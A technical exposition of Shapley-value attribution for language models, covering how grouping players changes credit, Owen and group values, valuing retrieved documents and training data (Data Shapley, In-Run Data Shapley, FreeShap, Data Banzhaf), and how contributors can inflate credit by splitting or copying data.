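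The choice of absence rule changed the scores but had little effect on their order. On 100 questions for the smaller model Qwen3-VL-4B, the team compared attention masking with five other methods, such as blurring the absent parts of the image or painting them black. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the method, but each method's ranking of the questions correlated with the ranking under attention masking at 0.95 or more. When the team removed the whole image, attention masking came closest to the model's real text-only answer, which is a reason to prefer it when the model's internals are accessible.

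Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues then used the score to change the models' behaviour. Adding it as a penalty during further training raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by an average of 4.5 points across eight models, compared with the same training without the penalty. In another experiment, an automatic search for instructions that lowered the score corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, while a fixed neutral instruction corrected 7. But the search ran only on questions the model had got wrong, and each question had two possible answers, so any change was a correction. To judge the search, one would need to know how many right answers it would have made wrong.

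## How the size of the players changes their credit

In Mohammadi's word game, "5 hours" is one player. A researcher could also split "5" from "hours", or join the whole phrase "with a total travel time of 5 hours" into one player. This choice affects more than how detailed the result is, because the credit a phrase receives as one player often differs from the summed credit of its words. The dividends of the game show when the two amounts differ and which is larger.

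### What merging does to a joint product

*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) merges a group C of c players into a single player and leaves the others separate, so the merged game has n − c + 1 players. A coalition that includes the merged player has the same value as the original coalition with all of C in that player's place. Merging therefore only drops the coalitions that contain only some of C, and it requires no new model runs.

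The effect on credit follows from the rule that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally. Take a set of players with a dividend, and suppose k of them are inside the group and m are outside it. Before merging, the group collects k of the k + m equal shares. After merging, its k members are a single player next to m outsiders, so the group collects one share out of m + 1:

$$\frac{k}{k+m}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{m+1}$$

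The group's share shrinks by m(k − 1)/((k + m)(m + 1)). This is zero if m = 0, because the group keeps everything its members produce among themselves, or if k = 1, because a single member counts as one player either way. Otherwise, the group loses credit if the dividend is positive and gains credit if it is negative, because it then bears less of the deduction. The outsiders' credit changes by the opposite amount, since the total stays the same.

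Both directions are possible in a prompt with a question *a* and two sentences *b* and *c*. In the earlier example, either sentence was enough to answer the question. In a variant, each sentence states half of the necessary fact, so the model needs all three players to answer.

| | *a*, all separate | *b* + *c*, all separate | *a*, after merging | *bc* as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
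| Both sentences are necessary | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When either sentence is enough, the three players together have a dividend of −1. The sentences receive two thirds of this deduction as separate players but only half as one player, so merging them raises their combined credit from 1/3 to 1/2. When both sentences are necessary, the only dividend is 1, for all three players together, and merging the sentences reduces their share of it from 2/3 to 1/2.

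Counting the orders in which the players join gives the same result. Merging *b* and *c* keeps only the orders in which they join one directly after the other, and drops the two in which the question joins between them. If either sentence is enough, the question completes the answer in both dropped orders, so it loses credit when they are removed. If both sentences are necessary, a sentence completes the answer in those orders, so the sentences' combined credit falls.

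Merging doesn't always raise the joint credit of players who can replace each other. Suppose the model can answer correctly from either sentence, even without the question. The sentences are then perfect substitutes and get 1/2 each. Merged into one player they get 1, which is the same total, because their negative dividend involves no outsider. Flores and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Ilya Segal that merging any two players raises their joint credit if outsiders make them less complementary, and lowers it if outsiders make them more complementary. In the first row of the table, the question makes the sentences less complementary, because they duplicate each other only when it is present.

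The effect can be large for long passages. Suppose an answer requires all nine words of a sentence and one word elsewhere in the prompt. The nine words get 9/10 of the credit in total when each word is a player, but the sentence gets 1/2 when it is a single player. Flores and colleagues compare such a game to a vote that must be unanimous, where a party's number of seats doesn't affect its power. For most prompts, treating the sentence as a single player seems better, since a sentence shouldn't become more important because someone has cut it into more pieces.

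### Regrouping the flight question

Mohammadi tested how much the size of the players matters on the sixteen flight questions, using Qwen 3.8 27B. One game merges the 49 words, punctuation marks and line breaks into ten spans, such as "Flight A:", "costs $200," and the whole answer instruction. Another keeps the two prices and two travel times as separate players and merges all the remaining text into a fifth player. The total to divide is the same in every version because the complete prompt and the prompt of underscores don't change.

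The table shows the median attribute share for each version. For comparison, the next column shows what the share would be if every player had equal credit.

| Players | Median attribute share | Share under equal credit | Prompts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 words, punctuation marks and line breaks | 19.1% | 8.2% | 50,000 (sampled) |
| Ten spans | 40.8% | 40% | 1,024 (exact) |
| Four attribute values and everything else | 64.7% | 80% | 32 (exact) |

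Both regroupings raised the share on all sixteen questions. The increase has three causes, and only one is the change in how dividends are split.

In the game with ten spans, the price player is "costs $200," and the travel-time player is "with a total travel time of 5 hours." The attribute share now includes credit for the surrounding words, which counted against it in the word game, so it measures something different. This change does not affect the game with five players, where the prices and travel times are separate from the surrounding words.

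Another cause is taking absolute values. Words that push toward A and words that push toward B both add to the denominator when they are separate players, but they cancel inside one player. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the main flight question, from the previous section, the absolute credits of the 45 other players add up to about 6.3, but their signed credits add up to only about −3.0. Treating the signed sum as the credit of one player would raise the attribute share from 11% to about 21% without changing the credit of any word.

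The remaining cause is the merging itself. Suppose the four attribute values and the two flight labels have a joint dividend. If all six are separate players, each gets a sixth, so the attribute values get four sixths in total. If the labels are instead part of the merged remainder, five players share the dividend and the attribute values get four fifths.

Mohammadi does not report how much each cause contributes. A researcher could find out by adding up the 49 signed credits within each span and computing the share from those sums. That share would include the neighbours' credit and the cancellation, so any remaining difference from the ten-span game's share would come from the merging itself.

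Merging other text into larger players doesn't always raise the attribute's share of the absolute credit. In an example by Mohammadi, player *a* is the attribute. Alone, *a* adds 1, *b* subtracts 1/3 and *c* has no effect, and the three together have a dividend of −1. The Shapley values are 2/3, −2/3 and −1/3, so *a* has 2/5 of the absolute credit. If *b* and *c* become one player, *a* gets 1/2 and the pair gets −5/6. The attribute's share falls to 3/8 because *a* now receives half of the joint deduction instead of a third. If the attribute values had no joint dividends with the other text, merging that text could never lower their share.

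Prices and travel times therefore hold a minority of the credit in the word games but almost two thirds in the game with five players. Mohammadi emphasises that the merged remainder still kept more than a third of the credit. If all five players had equal credit, the remainder would have only 20%, so by that standard it looks strong, while prices and travel times look weak. Among 49 players, however, prices and travel times have more than twice the average credit. A statement like "19% of the answer depends on the product" is meaningless without the list of players.

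Unlike resizing the players, changing the list of words that count as attributes leaves every player and its credit unchanged. But when Mohammadi also counted content words such as "flights" and "costs", the option labels, and the main words of the instruction, the median share in the word game rose from 19.1% to 75.7%.

### Credit for a group and for its members

One way to credit a phrase is to compute each word's credit in the game where words are the players, then add up the credits of the words in the phrase. These sums are easy to compare across groupings because each word's credit stays the same. But this method saves no model runs, and the sum depends on how finely the phrase is divided.

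Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use an invented credit-scoring model to show that the credit given to the same information can depend on how it is divided into players. Suppose a customer has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. A bank can store the number of payments up to three months late and the number more than three months late, 0 and 40, or the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, 40 and 40. The model also uses the customer's income, and either the income or the late payments are enough to raise its output from about 0 to about 1. In the first case, the count of 0 has no effect, and the late payments get 1/2 of the credit. In the second, each of the three inputs is enough alone, so the two payment counts together get 2/3. If the two counts are combined into a single player, that player gets 1/2 in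 both cases. Token games have a similar problem, because models differ in how they split a word into tokens, and the summed credit of the pieces can depend on the split.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) avoids the problem by sorting all the players into groups and applying Shapley's formula to the groups. Each group with at least one member in a set then receives an equal share of that set's dividend. This method satisfies all the axioms at the level of groups and takes much less computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than 10^13.

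The drawback of grouping players is that the credit no longer shows what each one contributed. In an example about car insurance, Jullum and colleagues put 23 features into three groups, which were personal information, track record and the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim and the track record raised it. The result does not show whether the doctor's age or profession mattered. A group of two strong features with opposite effects could even get a credit of zero.

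Jullum and colleagues prove that groupShapley agrees with summing afterwards if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The proof needs independence because their absence rule fills in missing features with values that fit the present ones. Correlated features then carry information about each other, which can create dividends between groups even if the model itself has none.

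These conditions are stricter than they need to be. If a dividend belongs to a pair of players from two different groups, either method gives each group half of it. This explains a result from Jullum and colleagues' simulations with ten features. In a linear model with added products of two features, interactions between groups did not widen the gap between the methods, but correlation between the features did. They also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features. Since that model also contains only pairwise interactions, the exact values must agree, and the gap is presumably an estimation error from the 1,000 random draws.

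Flores and colleagues merge only the group they want to evaluate and leave the other players separate. Their Shapley group value is useful for choosing a group, because the players with the highest individual credits don't always make the best team. In one example network, a go-between connects two hubs that each have three other contacts. A coalition of two or more people has a value of 1 if its members form a connected network and 0 otherwise. The hubs have the highest individual values, 0.39 each, and the go-between has 0.36. But the best pair is one hub and the go-between, with a group value of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the two hubs. Someone with room for only two sentences in a prompt could likewise miss the best pair by choosing the two with the most credit.

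The drawback is that each group value comes from a different game, so the values of several groups may not add up to the total. When either sentence is enough, *b* and *c* together have a group value of 1/2 and *a* has 2/3, which add up to 7/6 instead of 1. The method also still takes a lot of computation, because most of the players remain separate.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives credit to groups and also to their members. It works in two stages:

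1. Treat the groups as players and compute their Shapley values. This step uses each group's marginal contribution to every set of other groups.
2. Divide each of those marginal contributions among the group's members. To do this, keep the other groups in the set fully present, let the members join one at a time, and average each member's contribution over all the orders. Then average over the sets of other groups with the weights from the first stage.

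This is the same as averaging over only those orders in which the members of each group join without interruption. In terms of dividends, with g(S) for the number of groups that have a member in S and k_i(S) for the number of members of S that come from player *i*'s group, the Owen value is

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{g(S)\,k_i(S)}$$

If *b* and *c* form a group, the Owen value gives 1/2 to the question and 1/4 to each sentence in both versions of the example. The members' credits add up to the group's credit, and the groups' credits add up to the total.

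The Owen value does not preserve symmetry between players in different groups. When all three players are necessary, they have identical roles in the game, but the question gets twice as much credit as either sentence because it has a group to itself. The choice of groups therefore affects every player's credit. This is reasonable if the groups are units people would recognise, such as sentences, but hard to defend if someone chooses them after seeing the results.

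The Owen value could give word-level credits for the flight question that add up to the credits of the ten spans. Calculating it exactly would take about 540,000 prompts, more than the 50,000 in Mohammadi's sampled estimate, but would have no sampling error. The exact Shapley values of 49 separate players would take 560 trillion prompts.

### Retrieved documents as players

Whole sentences and documents make good players because removing one usually leaves readable text, which avoids the main objection to using single words as players. Also, most interactions between the words of a sentence involve no words outside it, and merging the words into one player doesn't change their total credit from those interactions.

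In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) use documents as players to work out how a search service could pay the people whose texts it summarises. A language model summarises the documents in a coalition S, and v(S) is that summary's quality score. The user's query is always included and gets no credit.

Their test uses Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two queries for each product, such as "How is the quality of the wireless controller?" For each query, a search step finds the eight most relevant reviews, which are the players. Eight players form 255 non-empty coalitions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a summary for each one. GPT-4o then rated how well each summary covered the relevant information, from 0 to 10. Because the ratings varied from run to run, Ye and Yoganarasimhan averaged four ratings per summary. The summaries also varied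 from run to run, and this variation accounted for about 53% of the total variance in the scores.

For the controller query, a review that compared the controller's quality with other versions got the most credit, 1.83. One that mostly discussed shipping and gifts got the least, 0.17. The eight credits add up to 9.0, the score of the summary of all eight reviews. If the service split the 9.0 equally, every review would get 1.125, more than six times what the shipping review contributed. Another shortcut that needs little computation is to pay each review in proportion to its relevance to the query. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that both shortcuts lead to highly unfair payments. Both tend to reward a writer who posts many similar reviews, whether or not these add anything to the summary.

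Payments based on Shapley values are only as good as the scores used to calculate them. A coverage rating does not reward a review for being true, and a false claim that appears in no other review could earn its writer a lot. Ye and Yoganarasimhan designed the method to work with any score, including user ratings, so a service could replace the coverage rating.

The exact calculation costs about $1.30 per query. For a search engine with 400 million queries a month, that would be $520 million. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore propose Cluster Shapley, which merges similar documents:

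1. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen limit.
2. Join the documents of each group into one long document and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
3. Split each group's credit equally among its documents.

With four groups instead of eight documents, the model writes 15 summaries instead of 255. In the tests on Amazon reviews, grouping gave a better balance of computation and accuracy than sampling random orders or than Kernel SHAP, a common method that estimates Shapley values by regression.

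Ye and Yoganarasimhan prove that the error in a document's credit is at most the sum of two parts. One comes from estimating the groups' credits and is zero when those estimates are exact. The other, which they call coarsening bias, is the difference between the document's true Shapley value and an equal share of its group's exact credit. A lower distance limit usually reduces this bias but produces more groups, which require more model runs.

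Grouping documents by similarity can leave the bias in place if documents that contribute the same end up in different groups. Suppose three reviews state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for a good summary. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If all three are in one group, splitting the group's credit equally gives each review this value. But if the wording of one review puts it just outside the similarity limit, it gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

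Ye and Yoganarasimhan also argue that Shapley values discourage redundant content, because each of several duplicates gets little credit. But a writer can still gain credit by posting duplicates. If two writers state the same fact in one review each, both get 1/2. If one of them posts a second copy and the search step retrieves all three reviews, each review gets 1/3, so the writer with two copies gets 2/3. Grouping reviews by similarity doesn't prevent this, because all three go into one group and split its credit equally. Merging each writer's reviews into one player restores the even split. Owners of training data could divide their collections to gain credit in the same way. *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues, covers credit for groups of training examples, where this matters.

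## Training examples as players

In a data game, a coalition is a set of training examples, and its value is the test score of a model trained only on that set. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced this game and called its Shapley values Data Shapley. Examples outside the coalition are absent throughout training, so each coalition requires training a separate model.

A player can be a single example or all the examples from one source. Ghorbani and Zou trained models on British patient records to predict who would develop cancer, and treated the 22 health centres that supplied the records as players. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made the predictions worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this was because age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full dataset, but Nottingham's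 healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age.

Three other tests used training sets in which 10% or 20% of the examples had been deliberately mislabeled. Checking the examples in order of Data Shapley value, lowest first, uncovered the wrong labels sooner than ordering them by the effect of leaving each one out. For two of the three models, the leave-one-out order did about as badly as a random order.

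The full training set is only one of the 2^n coalitions. The values of the others come from models that no one will use, yet an example's credit is an average over all the coalitions. Training also depends on random starting parameters and a random ordering of the examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce models with different strengths, but Data Shapley is meant to assign the same credits for both. It measures how much an example helps a learning procedure, which is useful to a hospital deciding whose records to buy, but much less useful to an engineer who wants to know which texts made one particular model good at algebra.

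Adding n examples one at a time in a random order takes n training runs. Ghorbani and Zou shortened each order by stopping once the score came close to that of the full dataset and counting all later contributions as zero. This was practical for their small models, but language models are too large for it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, needed about four days on one A100 processor to train GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. At that rate, a single order of 1,000 players could take 11 years.

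### One training run as a series of small games

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by defining a different game. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the progress made at each step of a single training run among the examples used in that step.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a language model is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, each showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At step t, the algorithm takes a small batch B of examples and moves the parameters w against the sum of their gradients:

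$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_{z\in B}g_z$$

Here g_z is the gradient of example z at the current parameters, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The players in the step game are the examples in the batch. An absent example contributes no gradient to this step, and the value is the resulting change in the loss on a separate validation text:

$$v_t(S)=\ell_{val}\Bigl(w_t-\eta\sum_{z\in S}g_z\Bigr)-\ell_{val}(w_t)$$

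With no players present the parameters stay where they are, so the reference has value zero. A batch of 16 examples still has 65,536 coalitions, and training takes many thousands of steps. But each step is small, so a Taylor expansion describes the change in loss well. With g_val for the gradient of the validation loss and H for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves,

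$$v_t(S)\approx-\eta\sum_{z\in S}g_{val}\cdot g_z+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{z\in S}\sum_{z'\in S}g_z^{\top}Hg_{z'}$$

The first-order approximation keeps only the first sum. In that game, an example adds the same amount to every coalition, so its credit is

$$\phi_z=-\eta\,g_{val}\cdot g_z$$

The dot product is positive when training on the example and training on the validation text would change the parameters in similar ways. No two examples have a joint dividend here, so the Shapley value, the alone effect and the left-out effect are equal, and averaging over orders within a step makes no difference. The ideal form of TracIn, an earlier method, uses the same quantity without game theory.

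Interactions enter with the second sum. Each pair of examples has a dividend of η² g_zᵀHg_z′, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. Adding an example's own curvature term gives

$$\phi_z=-\eta\,g_{val}\cdot g_z+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{z'\in B}g_{z'}$$

Since no set larger than a pair has a dividend, this value lies exactly halfway between the alone effect and the left-out effect.

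An example outside the batch is a null player in that step. By additivity, an example's credit for the whole run is the sum of its credits in the steps that used it. Without the approximation, the credits of all examples would add up to the total change in validation loss over training.

The summed game matches the loss change of an actual training run only for the full dataset, although Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe it as the loss change of a run that uses only a subset of the data. For any smaller coalition, each step still starts from the parameters produced by training on the full dataset, so leaving out an example removes its direct effect on that step but keeps its influence from earlier steps. If a text teaches the model notation that makes later mathematics papers easier to learn from, the papers get all the credit for that later progress. Retraining without the text would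 reveal its indirect contribution.

### A step with two examples

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently 1 and 0.5, and its validation loss is the sum of their squares. The loss is 1.25, its gradient is (2, 1), and its Hessian H has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The batch contains example *a* with gradient (3, 0) and example *b* with gradient (2, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Examples used | Parameters after the step | Validation loss | Value |
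|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0 |
| *a* | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| *b* | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.73 | −0.52 |
| *a* and *b* | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.34 | −0.91 |

Both dot products with the validation gradient are 6, so each example's first-order credit is −0.6. The total of −1.2 overstates the real change of −0.91 because both examples push the first parameter toward zero, where the loss is flatter. The second-order term adds 0.15 for *a* and 0.14 for *b*, so the credits become −0.45 and −0.46. These are the exact Shapley values of the table because this loss has no terms above second order.

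Helpful examples have negative credit in these formulas because they lower the loss. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use the opposite sign when they discuss their experiments, so negative credit there marks a harmful text.

Real learning rates are much smaller than 0.1, which makes the first-order formula more accurate. The 2025 version of the paper compares the formulas with estimates from 1,000 random orders for a batch of 16 texts. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest in the paper's training run, and 0.79 at 0.005. The formulas therefore solve the step game accurately, but this comparison doesn't test whether the step game agrees with retraining.

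### Computing the dot products during training

The obvious way to apply the formula is to compute every example's gradient separately, which loses the speed of processing a batch together. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found a shortcut for the layers that multiply an input by a table of weights. An example's gradient for such a table is the product of two short lists, the input **a** and the gradient **b** of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is then

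$$(\mathbf a_1\cdot\mathbf a_2)(\mathbf b_1\cdot\mathbf b_2)$$

For a table with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a million multiplications with about 2,000. For text, the same method requires a sum over pairs of token positions. Ordinary training already computes both lists, and the validation text can go through the model together with the batch.

In the 2025 version's timing test with GPT-2 small, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second. Computing first-order credits lowered this to 70.5, and second-order credits to 34.4. With a separate gradient for each example, the rates would have been 4.2 and 1.8. The shortcut, which avoids these separate gradients, is 17 to 19 times as fast, a little over half of the thirtyfold gain that the paper's text mentions. It requires the validation texts to be ready before training starts, unless someone saves intermediate versions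 of the model and approximates the credits later.

The formulas also assume the plain update above, but the runs used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to its past gradients. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use plain updates as an approximation and leave an efficient version for Adam-type optimizers to future work. The credits therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom for plain updates, but they may not add up to the actual fall in loss.

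### Harmful texts, mathematics and copyright

The main experiments use the Pile, a public collection of texts from web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other sources. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps, with 16 texts per step, and computed how much each text had helped the model on the Pile's validation data. About 16% of the texts had negative credit. A new model trained without them reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, also learned faster from the cleaned data.

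Some of the removed texts consisted only of blank space or strings of meaningless numbers, so a filter needing less compute might have caught them. Others looked normal and probably just differed from the validation data. Calculating the credits also required a first training run, so the saving benefits only someone who will train on the same texts again. For comparison, the team removed texts according to influence functions, which use the final model to approximate the effect of leaving a text out. This also helped, but slightly less.

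Because the method assigns credit at each training step, it can show when a source was useful. For a validation text about mathematics, papers from the preprint server arXiv received a far larger share of the credit than their share of the data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, but their credit then turned negative and later settled near zero. Wang, Mittal and colleagues think that the model first learns basic grammar and common knowledge from general text, after which specialised text matters more. Retraining-based Data Shapley can't show this change over time because it scores only finished models.

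For the copyright experiment, they took a text from the training data and had GPT-4 write new versions of it, from a close paraphrase to a different story on a similar topic. They then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their credit for each new version. The table gives the average rank of the original, where 1 is the highest credit. BM25 is a standard search score based on shared words.

| New version | BM25 | Influence function | First-order credit | Second-order credit |
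|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| Similar topic | 20,917.3 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

In one case, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, and the similar-topic version was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The two share few words, but the passage ranked near the top. Wang, Mittal and colleagues infer that some owners should receive a share of royalties even for output that does not resemble their work.

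The experiment shows that In-Run credit reflects more than copied wording, but it gives little support for paying royalties. A rank of 142 doesn't measure a text's share of the credit, and it means 141 others received more. The averages come from only three original texts. GPT-4 wrote the new versions, so the credits are for helping GPT-2 predict a story, not for helping it write one. No attribution method can settle whether that help creates a claim to payment, which is a legal and moral question.

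### Fine-tuning without repeated training

Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already learned from a large collection of text, using a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. A few thousand labelled film reviews, for instance, can teach it to sort reviews into positive and negative. Here the original data game is almost affordable, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, made it cheaper with a method called FreeShap. It keeps the coalitions of the original game but replaces the fine-tuned model with a formula:

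$$f_S(x)=K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

This is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new text x from the labels Y_S of the training examples in S, giving more weight to examples that are similar to x. K(x, S) contains the similarities between x and those examples, and K(S, S) contains the similarities among the examples. Two texts are similar if changing the pretrained model's parameters would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. FreeShap computes all the similarities once. For each coalition, it selects the rows and columns for the coalition's examples and solves the regression, without further fine-tuning.

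The credits measure each example's contribution to the regression, so their usefulness depends on how well the regression imitates fine-tuning. Wang, Lin and colleagues checked this on four language tasks, using the older model BERT and training sets of 500 examples. FreeShap's values correlated with estimates from actual fine-tuning at 0.57 to 0.84, compared with 0.28 to 0.68 for a rival shortcut that makes a single pass through the training data. FreeShap's agreement with fine-tuning is good enough to find groups of helpful or harmful examples, but hardly enough to set a price for each one.

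They also tested whether an example keeps the same sign, helpful or harmful, when the other training examples change. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets. With sets of 500, the left-out effect changed sign at least once for 86% to 98% of the examples, depending on the task. Random signs would change at least once for 94% of examples, so the observed signs carried almost no information. Shapley values changed sign for 18% to 56% of the examples, but that range rose to 44% to 66% with sets of 2,000. Calling an example "harmful" based on one dataset is therefore risky even with Shapley values.

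In another test, Wang, Lin and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels. Checking examples in order from the lowest FreeShap value to the highest found the flipped labels fastest in seven of eight experiments. With Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, removing the examples with the highest FreeShap values lowered accuracy faster than removing those that rival methods ranked highest. So far FreeShap covers only classification. Applying it to text generation is harder because each token depends on the ones before it.

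### Data Banzhaf

If chance in training moves a model's test score by half a point, the difference between two scores may say more about chance than about the example that was added. Data Banzhaf, which Jiachen T. Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed in 2023, reduces this problem by averaging differently:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value is the average that TokenSHAP takes before rescaling, and it gives every coalition the same weight. In Shapley's formula with ten players, the empty coalition and the coalition of all nine other players each have a weight of one tenth, so noise in the few scores they involve has a large effect. If each of the 1,024 coalition scores contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a player's value has a standard deviation of 0.22 for Shapley and 0.06 for Banzhaf.

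The Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the total, which matters for dividing a payment but not for ranking examples. They also mostly reflect coalitions of about half the data, where adding one example may change little, so less noise does not guarantee a clearer ranking.

Ghorbani and Zou state that the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions determine Shapley's formula up to a constant factor. Data Banzhaf is a counterexample because it meets all three conditions but uses different weights from Shapley's, and only the efficiency condition rules it out.

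### Choosing data by rank

Data Shapley is most often used to pick the examples with the highest values for training. This works in some published experiments and not in others. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example of three data owners. The test questions are split equally among subjects A, B and C, and a model answers the questions on a subject correctly if it has trained on that subject.

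In one scenario, three owners each have data on a different subject. In another, owners 1 and 2 both have the same data on A and B, and owner 3 has data on C. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. But in the second, a buyer who can afford two datasets will reach a score of 2/3 with data from owners 1 and 2, and 1 with data from owners 1 and 3. The buyer can't tell this from the Shapley values, because the overlap between owners 1 and 2 produces a dividend of −2/3 for the pair, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

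Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of Shapley values and any two subsets of the training data, there is a value function with those Shapley values that makes the first subset at least as good as the second, and another that makes it worse. A rule that uses only Shapley values therefore can't guarantee a better choice between the subsets than guessing. This is a worst-case result over all conceivable games, and real training produces a narrower range of them.

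Ranking works when some examples are simply bad. If replacing a mislabelled example with a clean one never lowers the score, the clean examples rank at the top. Ranking is also optimal if each example has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the total weight of the chosen examples and never falls as that total rises. Redundant datasets don't meet this second condition.

The experiments fit the theory. On clean data, the top-ranked examples trained a simple classifier about as well as a random subset of the same size, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were wrong, the top-ranked examples came close to that best subset or beat it. The team measured success on the same validation data it had used to compute the values. This should favour the ranking, so its poor result on clean data is stronger evidence against using it there.

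Random selection also did well in FreeShap's own selection test. When Wang, Lin and colleagues trained BERT on 2% of a film-review dataset, its accuracy rose 19.5 points over no training with examples chosen by FreeShap and 19.7 points with examples chosen at random. At 8%, the gains were 21.7 points with FreeShap and 20.2 with random selection. Three rival attribution methods did worse than random at both sizes.

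Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept that ranking can fail but blame the use of a single number for each example. Accuracy is an average over validation questions, so by additivity an example's value is an average of its values for the separate questions. Keeping those separate values costs almost nothing, because every trained model has already answered every question. Their method, NASH, chooses a set M that maximises

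$$\sum_{q}\Bigl(1-e^{-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(q)}\Bigr)$$

where φ_i(q) is the value of example i for question q, and λ controls how quickly further credit for the same question loses its worth. Starting from nothing, the method repeatedly adds the example that raises this sum most.

The three-owner example shows why the curve matters. With one question for each subject, owners 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, while owner 3 has a value of 1 for C. The combined values for A, B and C are (1, 1, 0) for owners 1 and 2, and (1/2, 1/2, 1) for owners 1 and 3. Both sets add up to 2, so ranking cannot separate them. With λ = 1, NASH gives owners 1 and 2 a score of 1.26 and owners 1 and 3 a score of 1.42, so it correctly selects owners 1 and 3.

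This works best if an example that helps with a question in one coalition never hurts performance on that question in another. Tian, Fan and colleagues found few violations of this condition. In their experiments, which included fine-tuning BERT and Llama 2 7B, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley ranking at every subset size. It also improved Data Banzhaf, whose ranking has the same fault. Shapley values can therefore help select data if the selection rule discounts credit for questions that the chosen examples already cover.

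### Copying and splitting a dataset

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, object that data values depend on many decisions outside the learning task, which casts doubt on the claim that the values are fair. One such decision is whether the player is an example, a document or a contributor. When payments depend on the values, contributors have a reason to influence that decision.

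Suppose a model scores 0.50 after training on one example, 0.70 after two different ones, 0.80 after three and 0.84 after four. Xenia owns three of the four examples and Yusuf owns the other. Extra copies of an example do not change the score.

| Players | Xenia's total | Yusuf's total |
|---|---|---|
| The two contributors | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Documents (Xenia has one with two examples and one with a single example) | 0.61 | 0.23 |
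| Single examples | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Single examples, each of Xenia's listed twice | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Yusuf's example gets the most credit when it is added first. With one other player, it is first in half of the orders, but with three others, it is first in only a quarter. Xenia therefore gains by splitting her data, even though the data and the final model stay the same. She gains again by listing duplicates, because one of the two copies tends to be added early. With enough copies, Yusuf's total would fall toward 0.04, the effect of leaving his example out.

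Paying for each example separately gives contributors no reason to split their examples among several names, since an example's credit doesn't depend on who submitted it. However, this method rewards copying. Treating each contributor's examples as one player stops copying, as it did for the product reviews, but rewards anyone who registers under several names. A payment scheme therefore needs another way to prevent the remaining problem, such as removing duplicates or checking identities.

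A data owner can also lose credit when a rival copies its data. In the second scenario of Wang, Yang and colleagues, owner 1's value is 2/3 without owner 2 and falls to 1/3 when owner 2 joins with the same data. Symmetry requires the two to receive equal credit, regardless of who copied whom.

Under In-Run Data Shapley, owners can't raise their total by splitting their data, but they can by copying it. The method's approximations have no dividends for sets larger than a pair, and merging or splitting players doesn't change an owner's share of a pair dividend. An owner's total is therefore the same whether the players are passages, documents or whole collections. But in the earlier two-parameter example, the loss falls by 0.51 if the batch contains only *a*, and by 0.84 if it contains two copies of *a*. Each copy gets 0.42, so the owner's total rises. The first-order formula gives each copy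 the full 0.60.

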